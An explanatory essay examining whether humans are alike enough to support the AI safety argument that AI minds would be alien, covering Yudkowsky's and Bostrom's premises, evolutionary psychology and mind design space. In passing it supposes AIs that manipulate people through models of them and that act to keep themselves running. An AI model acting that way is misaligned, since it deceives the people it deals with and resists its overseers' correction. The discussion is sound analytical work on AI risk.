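# How alike must humans be for the argument that AI minds would be alien?

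## The argument that we cannot predict an AI by imagining ourselves in its place

The alien-AI argument is used in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The argument is that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, and that this works because humans are alike, so it is a poor guide to what an AI will do. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was making it by 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a simpler version in 2012.

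Yudkowsky argued that humans are alike using a strong claim from evolutionary psychology, that all of us have the same complex mental machinery. Bostrom relied on a much weaker claim, that humans differ little from one another compared with the full range of possible minds. Whether the weaker claim is enough depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

### Predicting a person

Empathic inference is predicting what another mind will do by imagining what one would do in its place. When a man in a bar punches a stranger in the nose, onlookers can guess what comes next without knowing any neurology. They imagine being hit, feel some of the stranger's anger, and expect him to hit back. If he doesn't, they admire his restraint. People also use empathic inference when they rehearse an awkward phone call.

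Yudkowsky argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that we nearly have to predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place. A brain is so complicated, he says, that nobody could work out its behaviour from scratch in a lifetime, the way physicists worked out gravity. But each of us has a very similar brain, which we can put into roughly the same state to see what it does. *Empathic Inference*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki by a user called joaolkf, adds that this takes far less work than modelling a brain as a physical system. However, it does not reveal the mechanism, so you learn that the stranger will hit back but not why people do.

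Philosophers of mind use the name "simulation theory" for the idea that we understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* contrasts it with the rival "theory theory", on which people use a naive psychology to infer mental states from behaviour and circumstances, much as one might infer a fault in a car from its noise. The alien-AI argument relies on simulation theory, though it is compatible with people sometimes using both methods.

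Yudkowsky also distinguishes empathy from sympathy. He uses "empathy" to mean only predicting others by imagining oneself in their place. Sympathy is smiling because someone else smiles, and hurting because they hurt. He suggests that sympathy grew out of empathy in humans, since evolution had already given them the ability to mirror others and caring was a small further step. An AI would not need to develop this way. His example is an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It could build a separate model of the people it dealt with, as a "hypothesis like any other hypothesis", and use the model to get its way without feeling what they felt.

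### Where the habit misleads

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) compares how a human and an AI might respond to being punched. A human's blood races and hands form fists before any thought takes place. A young AI, Yudkowsky supposes, would register only an unexpected bad event, and the obvious remedy would be to stand somewhere else next time. With a little more knowledge of people, the AI might work out that the human had a reason for throwing the punch and would have aimed wherever its nose was. It might then ask the human to stop wanting to hit it. To think of hitting back on its own, the AI would need the idea that someone can be hostile to it as a whole, rather than to its memory chips or the traffic system it runs. It would also need the idea of an opponent, perhaps borrowed from chess, and some reason to think that a return punch would help. Hitting back, which feels so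 natural to humans, is a complex response that evolution produced in us.

This is a thought experiment about one imagined design, and Yudkowsky added an important qualification. He wrote that an AI would hardly have to reinvent retaliation on its own, because it would have read archives of the internet and found thousands or millions of hints that humans punch back.

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to things that are not human. The best-known illustration comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. The covers of old pulp science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect from another planet has a wholly different evolutionary history, so if it feels sexual attraction at all, it is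 presumably attracted to other giant insects. Yudkowsky doubts that the artist ever reasoned that all minds have similar tastes. More likely, the artist never considered the monster's mind and treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like height, that the monster would naturally notice.

Yudkowsky then imagines the illustrator's defense. Perhaps the insect starts out liking hard shells, the illustrator says, but after meeting humans it will see that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to prefer it. An insect that likes shells, however, has no reason to want to stop liking them. The illustrator has again assumed a human preference, this time as a supposedly neutral step in the monster's reasoning. Yudkowsky's point is that each step in a long argument for a humanlike conclusion is another chance to make this error.

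He also cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996). Their subjects firmly said that God can be in several places at once and attend to several events at a time. The experimenters then gave them stories in which, for instance, God saves people from drowning, and had them answer questions or retell the stories. In their answers and retellings, God was in one place, doing one thing after another. Another group got the same stories about a superintelligent computer, "Uncomp", whose sensors covered the whole earth. They also pictured it as like a person, though significantly less than the God group did. So people can believe that a being is unlike them and still imagine it as like them. But these errors were about location and attention, and it is a further step to conclude that people misjudge a machine's *motives* in the same way.

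Yudkowsky takes a real example of misjudged motives from biology. Before the 1960s, many biologists predicted what natural selection would do by asking, in effect, what they would do in its position. They expected pleasant results and found elaborate reasons why selection would produce them, but it didn't. Although selection is an imperfect stand-in for AI because it is not a mind, it does produce complex and ingenious designs, and biologists who imagined themselves in its place got wrong answers for decades.

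### The map of possible minds

The warning against predicting an AI by imagining ourselves in its place draws on the idea of mind design space. This is a map on which every possible mind has a place, and minds lie further apart the more they differ. Yudkowsky draws all of humanity as a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and leaves the rest of the map to other kinds of minds.

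So "AI", unlike "human", does not name one region on this map. Two AI designs, he writes, might differ from each other more than you differ from a petunia, with which you at least share some very old molecular machinery. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes a related comparison between artificial minds and extraterrestrials. Even a space alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, "not even to the slightest degree".

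### The argument in five steps

In numbered form the argument runs:

1. We predict other minds by using our own.
2. This works among humans because humans are alike.
3. An AI need not be like us.
4. So we cannot rely on the method for AI.
5. So an AI will probably lack human motives and be indifferent to us.

The first four steps are about a method and its limits. Step 3 uses the modest wording "need not", which is enough for step 4. If a method works because of a likeness, we have no reason to trust it where nobody has shown that likeness, though it may still sometimes give the right answer. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2001. He accepted that a reader might be quite sure that the first AIs would be humanlike in some particular way, and asked only that the reader first picture the alien version properly and then compare the two.

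Even when empathic inference fails, we can predict an AI in other ways. Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that the car will reach the airport, because he knows his friend's goal. Engineers can vouch for a bridge without a theory of bridges in general, because they chose a design they understand. Bostrom lists three ways to predict very capable AIs. If we know what goal the designers successfully built in, we can predict that the AI will pursue it. If the AI is a copy of a human brain, we can expect it to keep some of that human's motives. We can also ask what almost any agent would find useful in pursuing its goal, such as continuing to exist.

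Step 5, the forecast of indifference, is a stronger claim than step 4, as the magazine cover illustrates. Suppose the illustrator gives up the idea that a giant insect must desire a human woman. He no longer has a reason to paint that cover, but he has no new reason to paint a different one. The insect might ignore the woman, eat her, or, for all he knows, belong to a species that finds humans delightful. Rejecting a bad reason for one prediction doesn't justify a different prediction, such as the indifference forecast in step 5.

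That answer is indifference, which here means having no concern for human welfare for its own sake. It differs from hostility. Agent Smith, the computer program in *The Matrix* who confesses his disgust with humanity and shows it on his face, is as much a human projection as a robot that falls in love. An indifferent AI may still know what we want. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the worry is that a superintelligent AI "won't care what we want, not that it won't know".

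Even if we can't reliably predict an AI by imagining ourselves in its place, we need to know something about which minds people will build before we can conclude that it will be indifferent. Bostrom begins to supply this premise when he says that an AI with a simple goal, like counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to make than one with human values. That is a claim about engineering, and the similarity of humans to one another does not establish it. Yudkowsky warns readers against generalising over all possible minds, which applies to step 5 as much as to optimistic forecasts. His examples of what not to say are that AIs will attack with robot armies and that AIs will cure cancer.

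### When the texts appeared, and two versions of step 2

Yudkowsky launched *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. Its fourth chapter explains that our instincts about other minds are accurate only for humans, because humans were the only intelligent beings our ancestors dealt with. By 6 June 2006, he was answering a critic of its replacement in the mailing-list thread *Two draft papers*. When he announced the new draft, he called it the new standard introduction and asked readers to redirect their links from the older work. His draft of 31 August 2006 became the chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2008.

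On 24 June 2008 he posted *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, an essay on why humans are alike, and the next day he posted a sequel about the space of possible minds. The book also came out in 2008, but the chapter is older than the essays. Bostrom's paper, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012, quotes the passage about the monster and adopts the picture of a space of minds.

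These texts contain two versions of step 2, the claim that humans are alike. The strong premise is that every typical human has the same complex mental machinery, apart from minor variation and differences between the sexes. Yudkowsky argues for it in the chapter and again in the essay of 24 June, reasoning that a trait which needs many genes working together cannot evolve unless nearly everyone carries those genes. The weak premise is that differences between humans are small compared with differences between humans and other possible minds. Yudkowsky's map, with its tiny human circle, includes this premise too, but Bostrom states it on its own, without the genetic argument. He writes that human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster", so that even two wildly different personalities are near neighbours.

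The strong premise is a claim only about humans, and evidence from genetics and psychology could disprove it. The weak premise could be true even then, because people might differ in their mental machinery and still be close together within the much larger range of possible minds. But whether the weak premise is true depends on which other minds we compare with ours.

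## The strong premise: all humans share the same mental machinery

The strong premise comes from evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by the problems our ancestors had to solve to survive and reproduce. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky claims that complex adaptations in a sexually reproducing species are "necessarily universal". A complex adaptation is an evolved trait, such as a wing, that needs many genes working together. He argues that the human brain contains many of these adaptations, so we must all share them and be "very nearly clones".

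### What the claim rules out and what it allows

The claim rules out the X-Men, comic-book mutants born with elaborate powers that other people lack. It also rules out a new kind of human living alongside the old kind, as in some science fiction. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to genius and concludes that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot.

Yudkowsky allows minor variation. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, though both have wings. Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common advantages of this kind that happened to work well together, and each of his children would have inherited only about half of them. He also allows for broken genes, since a single mutation can disable a whole complex adaptation and leave a few people without something everyone else has.

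His last exception is sex. A species can keep both a male and a female design because neither can drive the other to extinction. So men and women may differ in their emotional makeup, but only where selection pushed them in opposite directions. Otherwise, a trait useful to one sex tends to appear in both, which is why men have nipples.

The rule applies only to what natural selection builds out of genes. One reply under the essay explained that it does not hold for ideas or artefacts, because people can change many parts of a design at once. An AI is an artefact, so the rule gives us no reason to expect it to have the same machinery as us or as another AI.

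As confirmation, Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and sexual jealousy. He adds that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. The expressions are his best evidence, because there is no obvious reason a smile must look the way it does. But a list of traits found in every society is weaker evidence about every individual, since a society can have jokes even if some of its members have no sense of humour. Culture also adds a lot of variety to whatever we inherit, and according to *Human Cognitive Diversity* (2024), humans are a particularly diverse species in behaviour, language and cognition.

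### Six genes at ten per cent

Yudkowsky's main argument rests on evolution building a complex adaptation one gene at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only to people who also carry gene A. While A is rare, B is nearly always useless, so selection can do little to spread B until A is common. Once several other genes depend on A, selection keeps A in place, because changing it would stop the others from working. If an adaptation needs six genes, each independently carried by ten per cent of people, the chance that someone has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each gene almost never occurs with the other five, so it brings almost no benefit and does not spread.

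A commenter under the essay objected that A need not be nearly universal before B can spread. If 20 per cent of people have A, and B does no harm without it, then selection for B is five times weaker than if everyone had A, which may still be enough for B to spread. The objection is sound for two genes, but selection for B weakens further with each additional gene it needs. If B needed five other genes, each carried by 20 per cent of people, it would help only one in 3,125 of its carriers. And if A is useful in its own right, it will usually go on spreading while B spreads. The two may therefore spread at the same time more than Yudkowsky's account suggests, but nearly everyone still ends up with both.

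The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the genes being inherited independently. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to children together, so useful combinations could turn up more often than the calculation implies. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) accepted that a very small number of cooperating genes might be inherited together for a time. But sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, and they wrote that linkage among 20 or more cooperating genes "is simply not observed".

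### A more cautious version

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, were writing for personality psychologists, who study how people differ. Genetics seemed to support this focus, since each person's combination of genes is unique. Tooby and Cosmides wanted to explain how people could differ so much genetically and still have a common human nature.

They answered that selection and sexual reproduction together tend to impose "relative uniformity at the functional level". They also thought that most heritable psychological differences (those due to differences in genes) were by-products of evolution, not complex adaptations.

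Tooby and Cosmides illustrate the "functional level" with three houses that have identical layouts but are made of wood, brick and stone. The houses are the same to the people living in them, but termites that eat the wooden house cannot move next door and eat the brick one. Tooby and Cosmides thought that parasites had made human bodies differ in a similar way. A germ adapts to the proteins that are most common among its hosts, so selection favours people with unusual proteins. The result is the same organs built from slightly different materials, with small differences in temperament or talent as a side effect.

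On this view, people differ mostly in degree. Suppose that everyone has the same mechanism for aggression, but that some people need less provocation to set it off. That difference could be heritable even though the mechanism is the same. Conversely, having two legs has zero heritability even though genes specify it, because we are all born with two and there are no differences for genes to explain. So finding that a personality trait is heritable does not show that people have different mental machinery.

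Tooby and Cosmides add that two people can share the mechanism that produces fear of snakes even if only one of them is afraid. The two may have had different experiences, or the mechanism may need a stronger trigger in one of them. Tooby and Cosmides compare the overall effect of genetic variation to starting with identical brains and then making 10,000 microscopic lesions, and a few larger ones, at random in each.

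They allow for more exceptions than Yudkowsky does. An adaptation that depends on a single gene can exist in some populations and not others, because it doesn't need other genes that might be missing. They also allow that the usual threshold for anger might differ slightly between populations that lived apart for long enough, though they expect such changes to be slow. One gene can also act as a switch between two designs. A gene on the Y chromosome does this for sex. Men also carry the thousands of genes that build female reproductive organs, but in men these genes are inactive or do something else.

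The paper is careful, but it still relies on an inference from bodies to minds. Virtually everyone has a stomach, a pancreas and two lungs, and Tooby and Cosmides saw no reason to think that selection had shaped our mental machinery in a fundamentally different way. This inference is reasonable for mental abilities that need many genes working together, but much weaker for mental traits that can be changed by one gene, or by many genes with small separate effects.

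### Small changes can spread quickly

In *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, Gregory Cochran, a physicist turned anthropologist, and the anthropologist Henry Harpending argue that minor adaptations can spread through a population within a few thousand years and have powerful effects. Their clearest example is lactase persistence, the ability to digest the sugar in milk as an adult. DNA from skeletons indicates that nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for it 7,000 to 8,000 years ago. About a quarter of people in central Europe had it 3,000 years ago, and about 80 per cent of people in central and northern Europe have it today.

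Cochran and Harpending also argue that populations in different regions probably came to have slightly different minds. This claim is disputed. They can cite ancient DNA as evidence about milk digestion, but their argument about minds relies heavily on assumptions about which mental traits past ways of life would have favoured.

Lactase persistence does not count against the universality of complex adaptations, and Tooby and Cosmides had already listed it as an example of what a single gene can do. Cochran and Harpending accept that there has probably been too little time since humans left Africa for *new* complex adaptations to evolve, but they challenge the idea that the remaining differences must have only slight effects. A change that is minor in the number of genes involved can still determine whether an adult can live on milk.

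They also point out that evolution can remove an adaptation much faster than it can build one. Fish that live in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years at most, because eyes use energy and no longer help. This threatens the strong premise more directly. Building an eye takes many genes in the right order, but one broken gene may be enough to ruin it, so the six-gene argument does not apply to an adaptation that selection has stopped maintaining.

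A commenter under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* suggested that perhaps nearly everyone has the most vital adaptations, but the less vital ones break so often that most people are missing several. If that is true of the mind, the strong premise holds only for the most vital machinery. The best candidate in the discussion for such a gap was face blindness, the inability to recognise people by their faces. A commenter called razib wrote that it might affect two per cent of people, many of whom hide it, and suspected that others fell somewhere between them and everyone else. Two per cent is a small minority, so face blindness could be one of Yudkowsky's exceptions, but people had long overlooked it, and there may be others like it.

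### Personality types kept in balance

Selection usually removes variation, because the better version of a gene spreads until everyone has it. But sometimes a trait is more useful when it is rare. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a species of moth that can be brown or green. Birds learn to look for the more common colour, so moths of the rarer colour survive more often. When that colour becomes the more common one, the birds switch to hunting it, so both colours persist.

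Razib suggested that human personalities might work in the same way, with several types, some of them rare, playing "games", and gave variation in a gene called DRD4 as an example. Another commenter pointed to blood types and to genes for resisting disease, which can also persist in several versions because each does better when it is uncommon. The reply was that these are single genes, and so belong to what Yudkowsky calls the "froth", a thin layer of variation above a deep pool of universal traits. Razib had largely anticipated this, conceding that DRD4 is a single gene and that the types might not be complex in Yudkowsky's sense.

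Showing that a personality type is itself a complex adaptation would take much more evidence, which Tooby and Cosmides describe using extraverts and introverts. The traits that make up each type would have to fit together in a way that served some purpose. Being an extravert would have to become less advantageous as extraverts became more common. And the balance this produced would have to match the actual proportions of extraverts and introverts. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had met all these tests.

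They thought that if such types did exist, everyone would carry the genes for all of them, because sexual reproduction would scramble separate sets of genes. A single gene or something in a person's surroundings would determine which type developed. A commenter made the same point about the uterus, saying that his body contained the genes for building one even though it hadn't.

But this defence makes the strong premise less useful to the alien-AI argument. Empathic inference relies on the machinery running in my head, and genes for a type I never became do not help me imagine being that type. Yudkowsky partly acknowledges this when he credits the science-fiction writer Larry Niven with the idea that our main experience of alien intelligence is meeting the opposite sex. Men and women share nearly all their genes but still sometimes predict each other badly.

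### How much variation is a problem?

Another commenter argued that even if the strong premise is true, we can predict almost nothing from it about what a person will do. Everyone may have the machinery for pity, but some people feel a great deal of it and psychopaths feel none. On this view, all we can conclude about a stranger is that he will feel some unknown amount of pity, possibly none. This goes too far, because we can also infer from a shared mechanism what is likely to set off pity and what people tend to do when they feel it. Still, we cannot infer from shared machinery how closely people will resemble one another in practice.

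The same is true of ability. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from an organisation that studies the likely course of AI, notes that human brains are extremely similar. Yet people's performance varies widely on the tasks we care about. Einstein and the village idiot may have nearly the same brain design, but the village idiot could not have worked out general relativity.

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion of Cochran and Harpending's book, one reader saw a conflict between Yudkowsky's position and the differences between autistic and other people. Another replied that everyone already knew humans were not identical, and asked how much variation was a problem, and for what. The hope that all humans would agree about morality may require them to be very much alike. But step 2 of the alien-AI argument, the claim that humans are alike, only has to explain why empathic inference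 works as well as it does among humans.

If researchers found a personality type with a complex mental mechanism that most people lack, the strong premise would be false. But people would still predict one another about as well as before, and that would still need an explanation. The discovery would refute step 2 only if the strong premise were the only way to support it. One commenter under the essay had already stated the weak premise, adding that people still vary enormously from a human point of view.

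## The weak premise: humans differ little compared with other possible minds

Bostrom argues that people seem to vary enormously only because we judge them on a scale learned from other people. The personalities of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the slapstick comedian Benny Hill may seem vastly different to us, he writes, but they are close neighbours among all logically possible minds.

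Most of Bostrom's evidence is about brains. Two people's brains, placed side by side, would clearly be the same kind of thing, and you might not be able to tell whose was whose. Under a microscope they would look even more alike, with the same cortical layers, types of neuron and surrounding chemicals. But he adds in a footnote that differences which look small can be "functionally profound". Nobody could tell from a slice of cortex whether a person spoke Welsh, let alone whether they would be kind to a stranger.

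### A ratio of distances

We can state the weak premise as a ratio, the typical distance between two humans divided by the typical distance between a human and a member of the comparison class. The comparison class is the set of minds against which we call human variation small. The smaller the ratio, the better the premise holds. If the ratio is close to one, a mind from the comparison class typically differs from a human about as much as another human does.

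To see how the ratio behaves in a toy case, suppose that k numbers describe any mind, one for each of k independent traits. Humans and other minds have the same average on every trait, but the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically lie from the average, is 1 for humans and 10 for other minds.

On any one trait, the squared difference between two humans averages 1² + 1² = 2. Over k traits the squares add up to 2k, so the root-mean-square distance between two people is about 1.41√k. For a human and another mind, the average square is 1² + 10² = 101 per trait, so the distance is about 10.05√k. The ratio is 1.41 / 10.05, or about 0.14. The √k cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on the number of traits as long as the spreads are the same for every trait.

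If people were three times as varied, the distance between two humans would grow to 4.24√k, but the distance from a human to another possible mind would barely change, so the ratio would still be 0.41. The human standard deviation would have to reach about 3.8 for the ratio to reach one half.

| Human spread | Spread of other minds | Distance between two humans | Distance from a human to another mind | Ratio |
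|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.41√k | 10.05√k | 0.14 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.24√k | 10.44√k | 0.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.14√k | 14.14√k | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 4.24√k | 100.04√k | 0.04 |

So the weak premise could stay true even if people were much more varied than we think. But the bottom row of the table is a reason for caution, because anyone can get a smaller ratio by adding stranger minds to the comparison class.

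The figure of 10 is arbitrary, because nobody has measured how widely possible minds vary. The ratio is also an average, so it doesn't determine where particular minds lie. In the toy case, about one other mind in six falls within two human standard deviations of the human average on any given trait, as nearly all humans do, but only about one in a hundred million does so on ten traits at once. The ratio would also be 0.14 if other minds varied no more than we do and their average lay ten units from ours on every trait. In that case, practically none of them would resemble us on any trait.

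### Neither premise implies the other

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) relies on the genetic argument for the strong premise when he draws all humans as a tiny dot on his map of possible minds. That argument bears only on how much humans differ from one another, since we can't learn from human genes how much other minds vary. Shared machinery is also neither enough nor necessary for human differences to be small.

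The strong premise could be true of a species while the weak premise is false. Its members might all start life with exactly the same complex machinery, a learning device so flexible that their surroundings determine what they become. One adult might want only to count grains of sand, and another only to calculate digits of pi. If we measure these adults by what they want, they may differ as much as the minds in the comparison class.

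A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay came close to describing humans this way, writing that if you cloned Einstein and raised him with wolves, you would get "a sort of smart wolf mind". Someone replied that a wolf raised by Einsteins would not become an Einstein, because it lacks the brain for it. Human brains presumably also limit what an upbringing can do, which is a reason to think that we aren't the imaginary species. But we could not infer those limits just from the fact that everyone has the same kind of brain.

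For the opposite case, suppose that humans come in two equally common types, and that one type has a complex mental mechanism the other lacks. In the toy case with 100 traits, let the two types lie ten human standard deviations apart on ten of the traits. The strong premise is now false, but the ratio only rises from 0.14 to 0.26. Two people of different types would be about 35 units apart, while a person and a typical other mind would be about 102 apart.

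### Which traits count

Yudkowsky's example of machinery you share with a petunia is ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Phil Goetz, a reader who agreed that the space of possible minds is very large, objected in the comments that this shared machinery is no evidence of likeness. He wrote that life on Earth uses roughly one set of Lego bricks, but Lego is very versatile. He compared the example to an argument he considered obviously wrong, that because every English document contains the word "the", two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu.

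One reader replied that Yudkowsky's point was about evolution, which has to keep its old parts, while AI designers don't have to. That is a fair reason to expect more variety among AIs, but it doesn't answer Goetz's objection that sharing a part with a petunia doesn't make you like one. Someone else asked why two foreign works couldn't be as different as *Hamlet* and a menu. The answer was that they could be, "but usually aren't". The weak premise is about typical distances, so it depends on what usually happens.

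Goetz's objection also applies to Bostrom's microscope comparison. Layers of cortex, neurons and neurotransmitters are building blocks that cats also have. Another commenter asked where cats would go on the map, since they have an amygdala, a prefrontal cortex and a cerebellum, and whether Yudkowsky could have argued for the psychological unity of mammals instead. If we judge similarity by brain parts, Arendt is close to Hill and also fairly close to a cat.

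*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) maps natural and artificial cognition in ways that show how much depends on the choice of axes. One map compares animals with nervous systems and artificial agents by computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency, which means roughly how much a system's own choices affect whether it goes on existing. A worm can die from a bad choice, whereas an engineer can restart a robot after almost any mistake. Living things therefore spread along the agency axis from simple organisms up to humans, while artificial agents cluster at the low end, far from humans. If skill at chess replaced agency, a chess program would be near the grandmasters and far from most people.

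The ratio also depends on which traits we count. If other minds vary no more than humans do on nine traits in ten, the ratio in the toy case rises from 0.14 to 0.41, the same as when we tripled the human spread on every trait. For a single trait, the ratio can exceed one. For example, fans of rival football teams differ more from each other in their loyalties than either differs from a machine that supports no team.

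No list of traits is neutral, but we want the weak premise to explain why empathic inference works among humans. The relevant traits are therefore the ones this inference depends on, such as what a mind wants, what angers it, and how its feelings lead to actions. Molecules and layers of cortex are relevant only as evidence about these traits.

### Anatomy, behaviour or goals

Two minds can be alike on one scale and unlike on another. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, notes that people use "alienness" for several properties. An AI may have capabilities that exceed ours but that we still recognise, or goals that diverge from ours but that we could still describe in human terms.

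Bostrom measures the distance between Arendt and Hill mainly by anatomy. A scale based on behaviour would be more useful for prediction. Yampolskiy (2014) suggests one in *The Universe of Minds*, where he proposes that two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs. He also points out that a person acts very differently when drunk, in pain or short of sleep, and treats the result as effectively a different mind. By behaviour, then, a well-rested person might be closer to a well-rested colleague than to themselves when short of sleep, even though their anatomy hardly changes.

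An AI that counts the sand on Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi have almost nothing in common in their final goals, meaning what they want for its own sake. But both would have a reason to keep themselves running, as Bostrom expects of almost any agent, and they might behave quite similarly while securing the means to do so. So other possible minds may differ more in their goals than in their behaviour.

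Humans may differ more in behaviour than in goals. A monk and a banker lead very different lives, but both want food, safety and the good opinion of some of the people around them. That would make the weak premise safer as a claim about goals than about behaviour, though even a small difference in goals might matter greatly if a very capable mind pursued its goals hard enough.

Any ratio also requires numerical distances, which many scales lack. One map by Solé and colleagues, of living things without neurons, has axes, but they warn that "the space is not metric" and place each system only relative to the others. Yampolskiy quotes a similar picture from the Czech computer scientist Ivan Havel, who imagined a space with an axis for every ability but accepted that for some abilities we can only say who has more, and for others only who has the ability at all. In practice, then, the weak premise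 is more of a ranking than a measurement. With traits like these, we could still judge that Arendt is nearer to Hill than to a machine that counts sand, but we could not calculate that she is seven times nearer.

### Compared with which minds?

Bostrom compares humans with every logically possible mind. In his talk *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan includes in that space the minds that have evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, the minds of creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI we might build.

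The ratio of human variation to variation among possible minds depends on which minds we include. It would be larger if we included only evolved minds, because an evolved alien would probably share some of our motives. Bostrom adds that an alien from a social species might even resent free-riders. It is disputed whether the ratio would also be larger if we included only highly intelligent minds. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay thought that minds would become more alike as they became more capable, and might converge on curiosity and altruism. But under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so very intelligent minds could still want almost anything.

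Yampolskiy uses the widest class of minds. He treats every mind as a program, and since a program is a string of binary digits, each mind corresponds to a number. To prove that there are infinitely many minds, he takes one with a favourite number, copies it, and raises the copy's favourite number by one. He can repeat this for ever. In a second proof, he delays every step of a mind's computation by one nanosecond, then by two, and so on. About 100 billion human minds have ever existed, and he concludes that the differences between them are "trivial" in this infinite space.

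Yampolskiy is right, but his result doesn't show that humans are alike, because any finite group is a negligible part of an infinite collection, however little its members have in common. He writes that the same could be said of dog minds and bug minds. It is equally true of a group consisting of one human, one wasp and one machine. The weak premise can explain why humans predict one another only if it is true of humans and false of some other groups.

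We also can't work out how far apart minds are by counting them. Yampolskiy's first proof produces endless copies of one mind that differ only in their favourite number. Suppose the original is Arendt. If favourite numbers don't count as a trait, every copy is as far from you as she is, and the ratio of the distance between humans to the typical distance between minds is about one. If they do count, the typical distance grows without limit as the numbers do, and the ratio falls to zero. It would be odd if how alike humans are depended on whether we count favourite numbers.

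An infinite class also makes it unclear what "typical" means. A typical distance is an average, and an average over an infinite list of minds can't weight them all equally, so we would have to count some minds more than others. Yampolskiy leaves the question of how minds are distributed to a future science he calls "intellectology". When a reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked why he should believe that the space of minds exists, someone answered that it exists as the integers do, as a useful abstraction. An abstraction can be useful without providing a population to average over.

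Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are up to about two to the trillionth power of these, and he warns that any generalisation about all of them has that many chances to be false. A commenter replied that this reasoning works for a property that depends on a single bit, but not for more general properties. For example, no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies to all of those minds and would still apply if there were more. So the number of possible minds is not good evidence that they vary widely in the traits that matter for prediction.

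The weak premise has more content when we specify what kind of minds we are comparing humans with. "Humans differ little compared with evolved minds" and "humans differ little compared with the programs that engineers could write this decade" are separate claims, and one could be true while the other is false.

### Four hard cases

Dogs belong to the comparison class, but they are closer to us than most other possible minds. Suppose that in the toy case a dog lies three human standard deviations from the human average on every trait. Its distance from a typical person is then about 3.16√k, which is more than twice the distance between two people but less than a third of the distance to a typical other mind. If humans are alike because they are close together compared with other possible minds, then humans and dogs are alike too. We do predict dogs by imagining ourselves in their place, which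 works well when somebody treads on a dog's paw but badly when the dog rolls in something dead. So a small ratio of distances doesn't guarantee that empathic inference will work.

A person without empathy is even closer to you. In the toy case with 100 traits, suppose that he is ordinary on 99 and five standard deviations below the human average on the other, concern for others. He is only about 6 per cent further from you than a typical person is, and his brain might look like anyone else's under Bostrom's microscope. But if you are alone with him and he could gain by hurting you, the unusual trait is the one you need to know about, and imagining yourself in his place will mislead you about it.

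Natural selection, which misled the biologists who imagined themselves in its place, does not belong to the comparison class. Yudkowsky puts it outside the map of minds, in a larger space of optimisation processes, which are things that steer towards particular results whether or not they have a mind. He also doubted that we would recognise AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, as a mind. One commenter complained that he was sorting minds from non-minds by hunch. Where he draws the line matters because including natural selection would increase the typical distance from humans, and so lower the ratio of human differences to that distance.

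The last case is a human brain scanned in enough detail to run as a program. Yampolskiy classes such copies with all other computer programs, so the copy counts as an artificial mind. It has no neurons, so its anatomy is nothing like ours, but it might behave almost identically to the original person. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay argued that the material makes no difference as long as the copy preserves the brain's relation between inputs and outputs. Someone replied that the copy might still run far more slowly or use far more energy, just as an ordinary computer slows down enormously when it simulates a quantum one.

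Yampolskiy proposes a behavioural test for this case. The original person questions the copy by text about passwords, recent dreams and other things only the two of them could know. Questions such as whether the copy is hungry should carry little weight, because the answers depend on having a body. Bostrom warns that the copying process, or later attempts to make the copy more intelligent, could corrupt its inherited motives. If neither did, the copy would be an AI more like the original person than any other human is, yet the ratio for the whole class of possible minds could still be tiny.

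## From possible minds to the AIs that people build

A program copied accurately from someone's brain would be very close to that person in mind design space, however large that space is. So the alien-AI argument needs a location premise to get from "an AI need not be like us" to "the AIs we build won't be like us". A location premise is a claim about where in mind design space the AIs that people build will lie.

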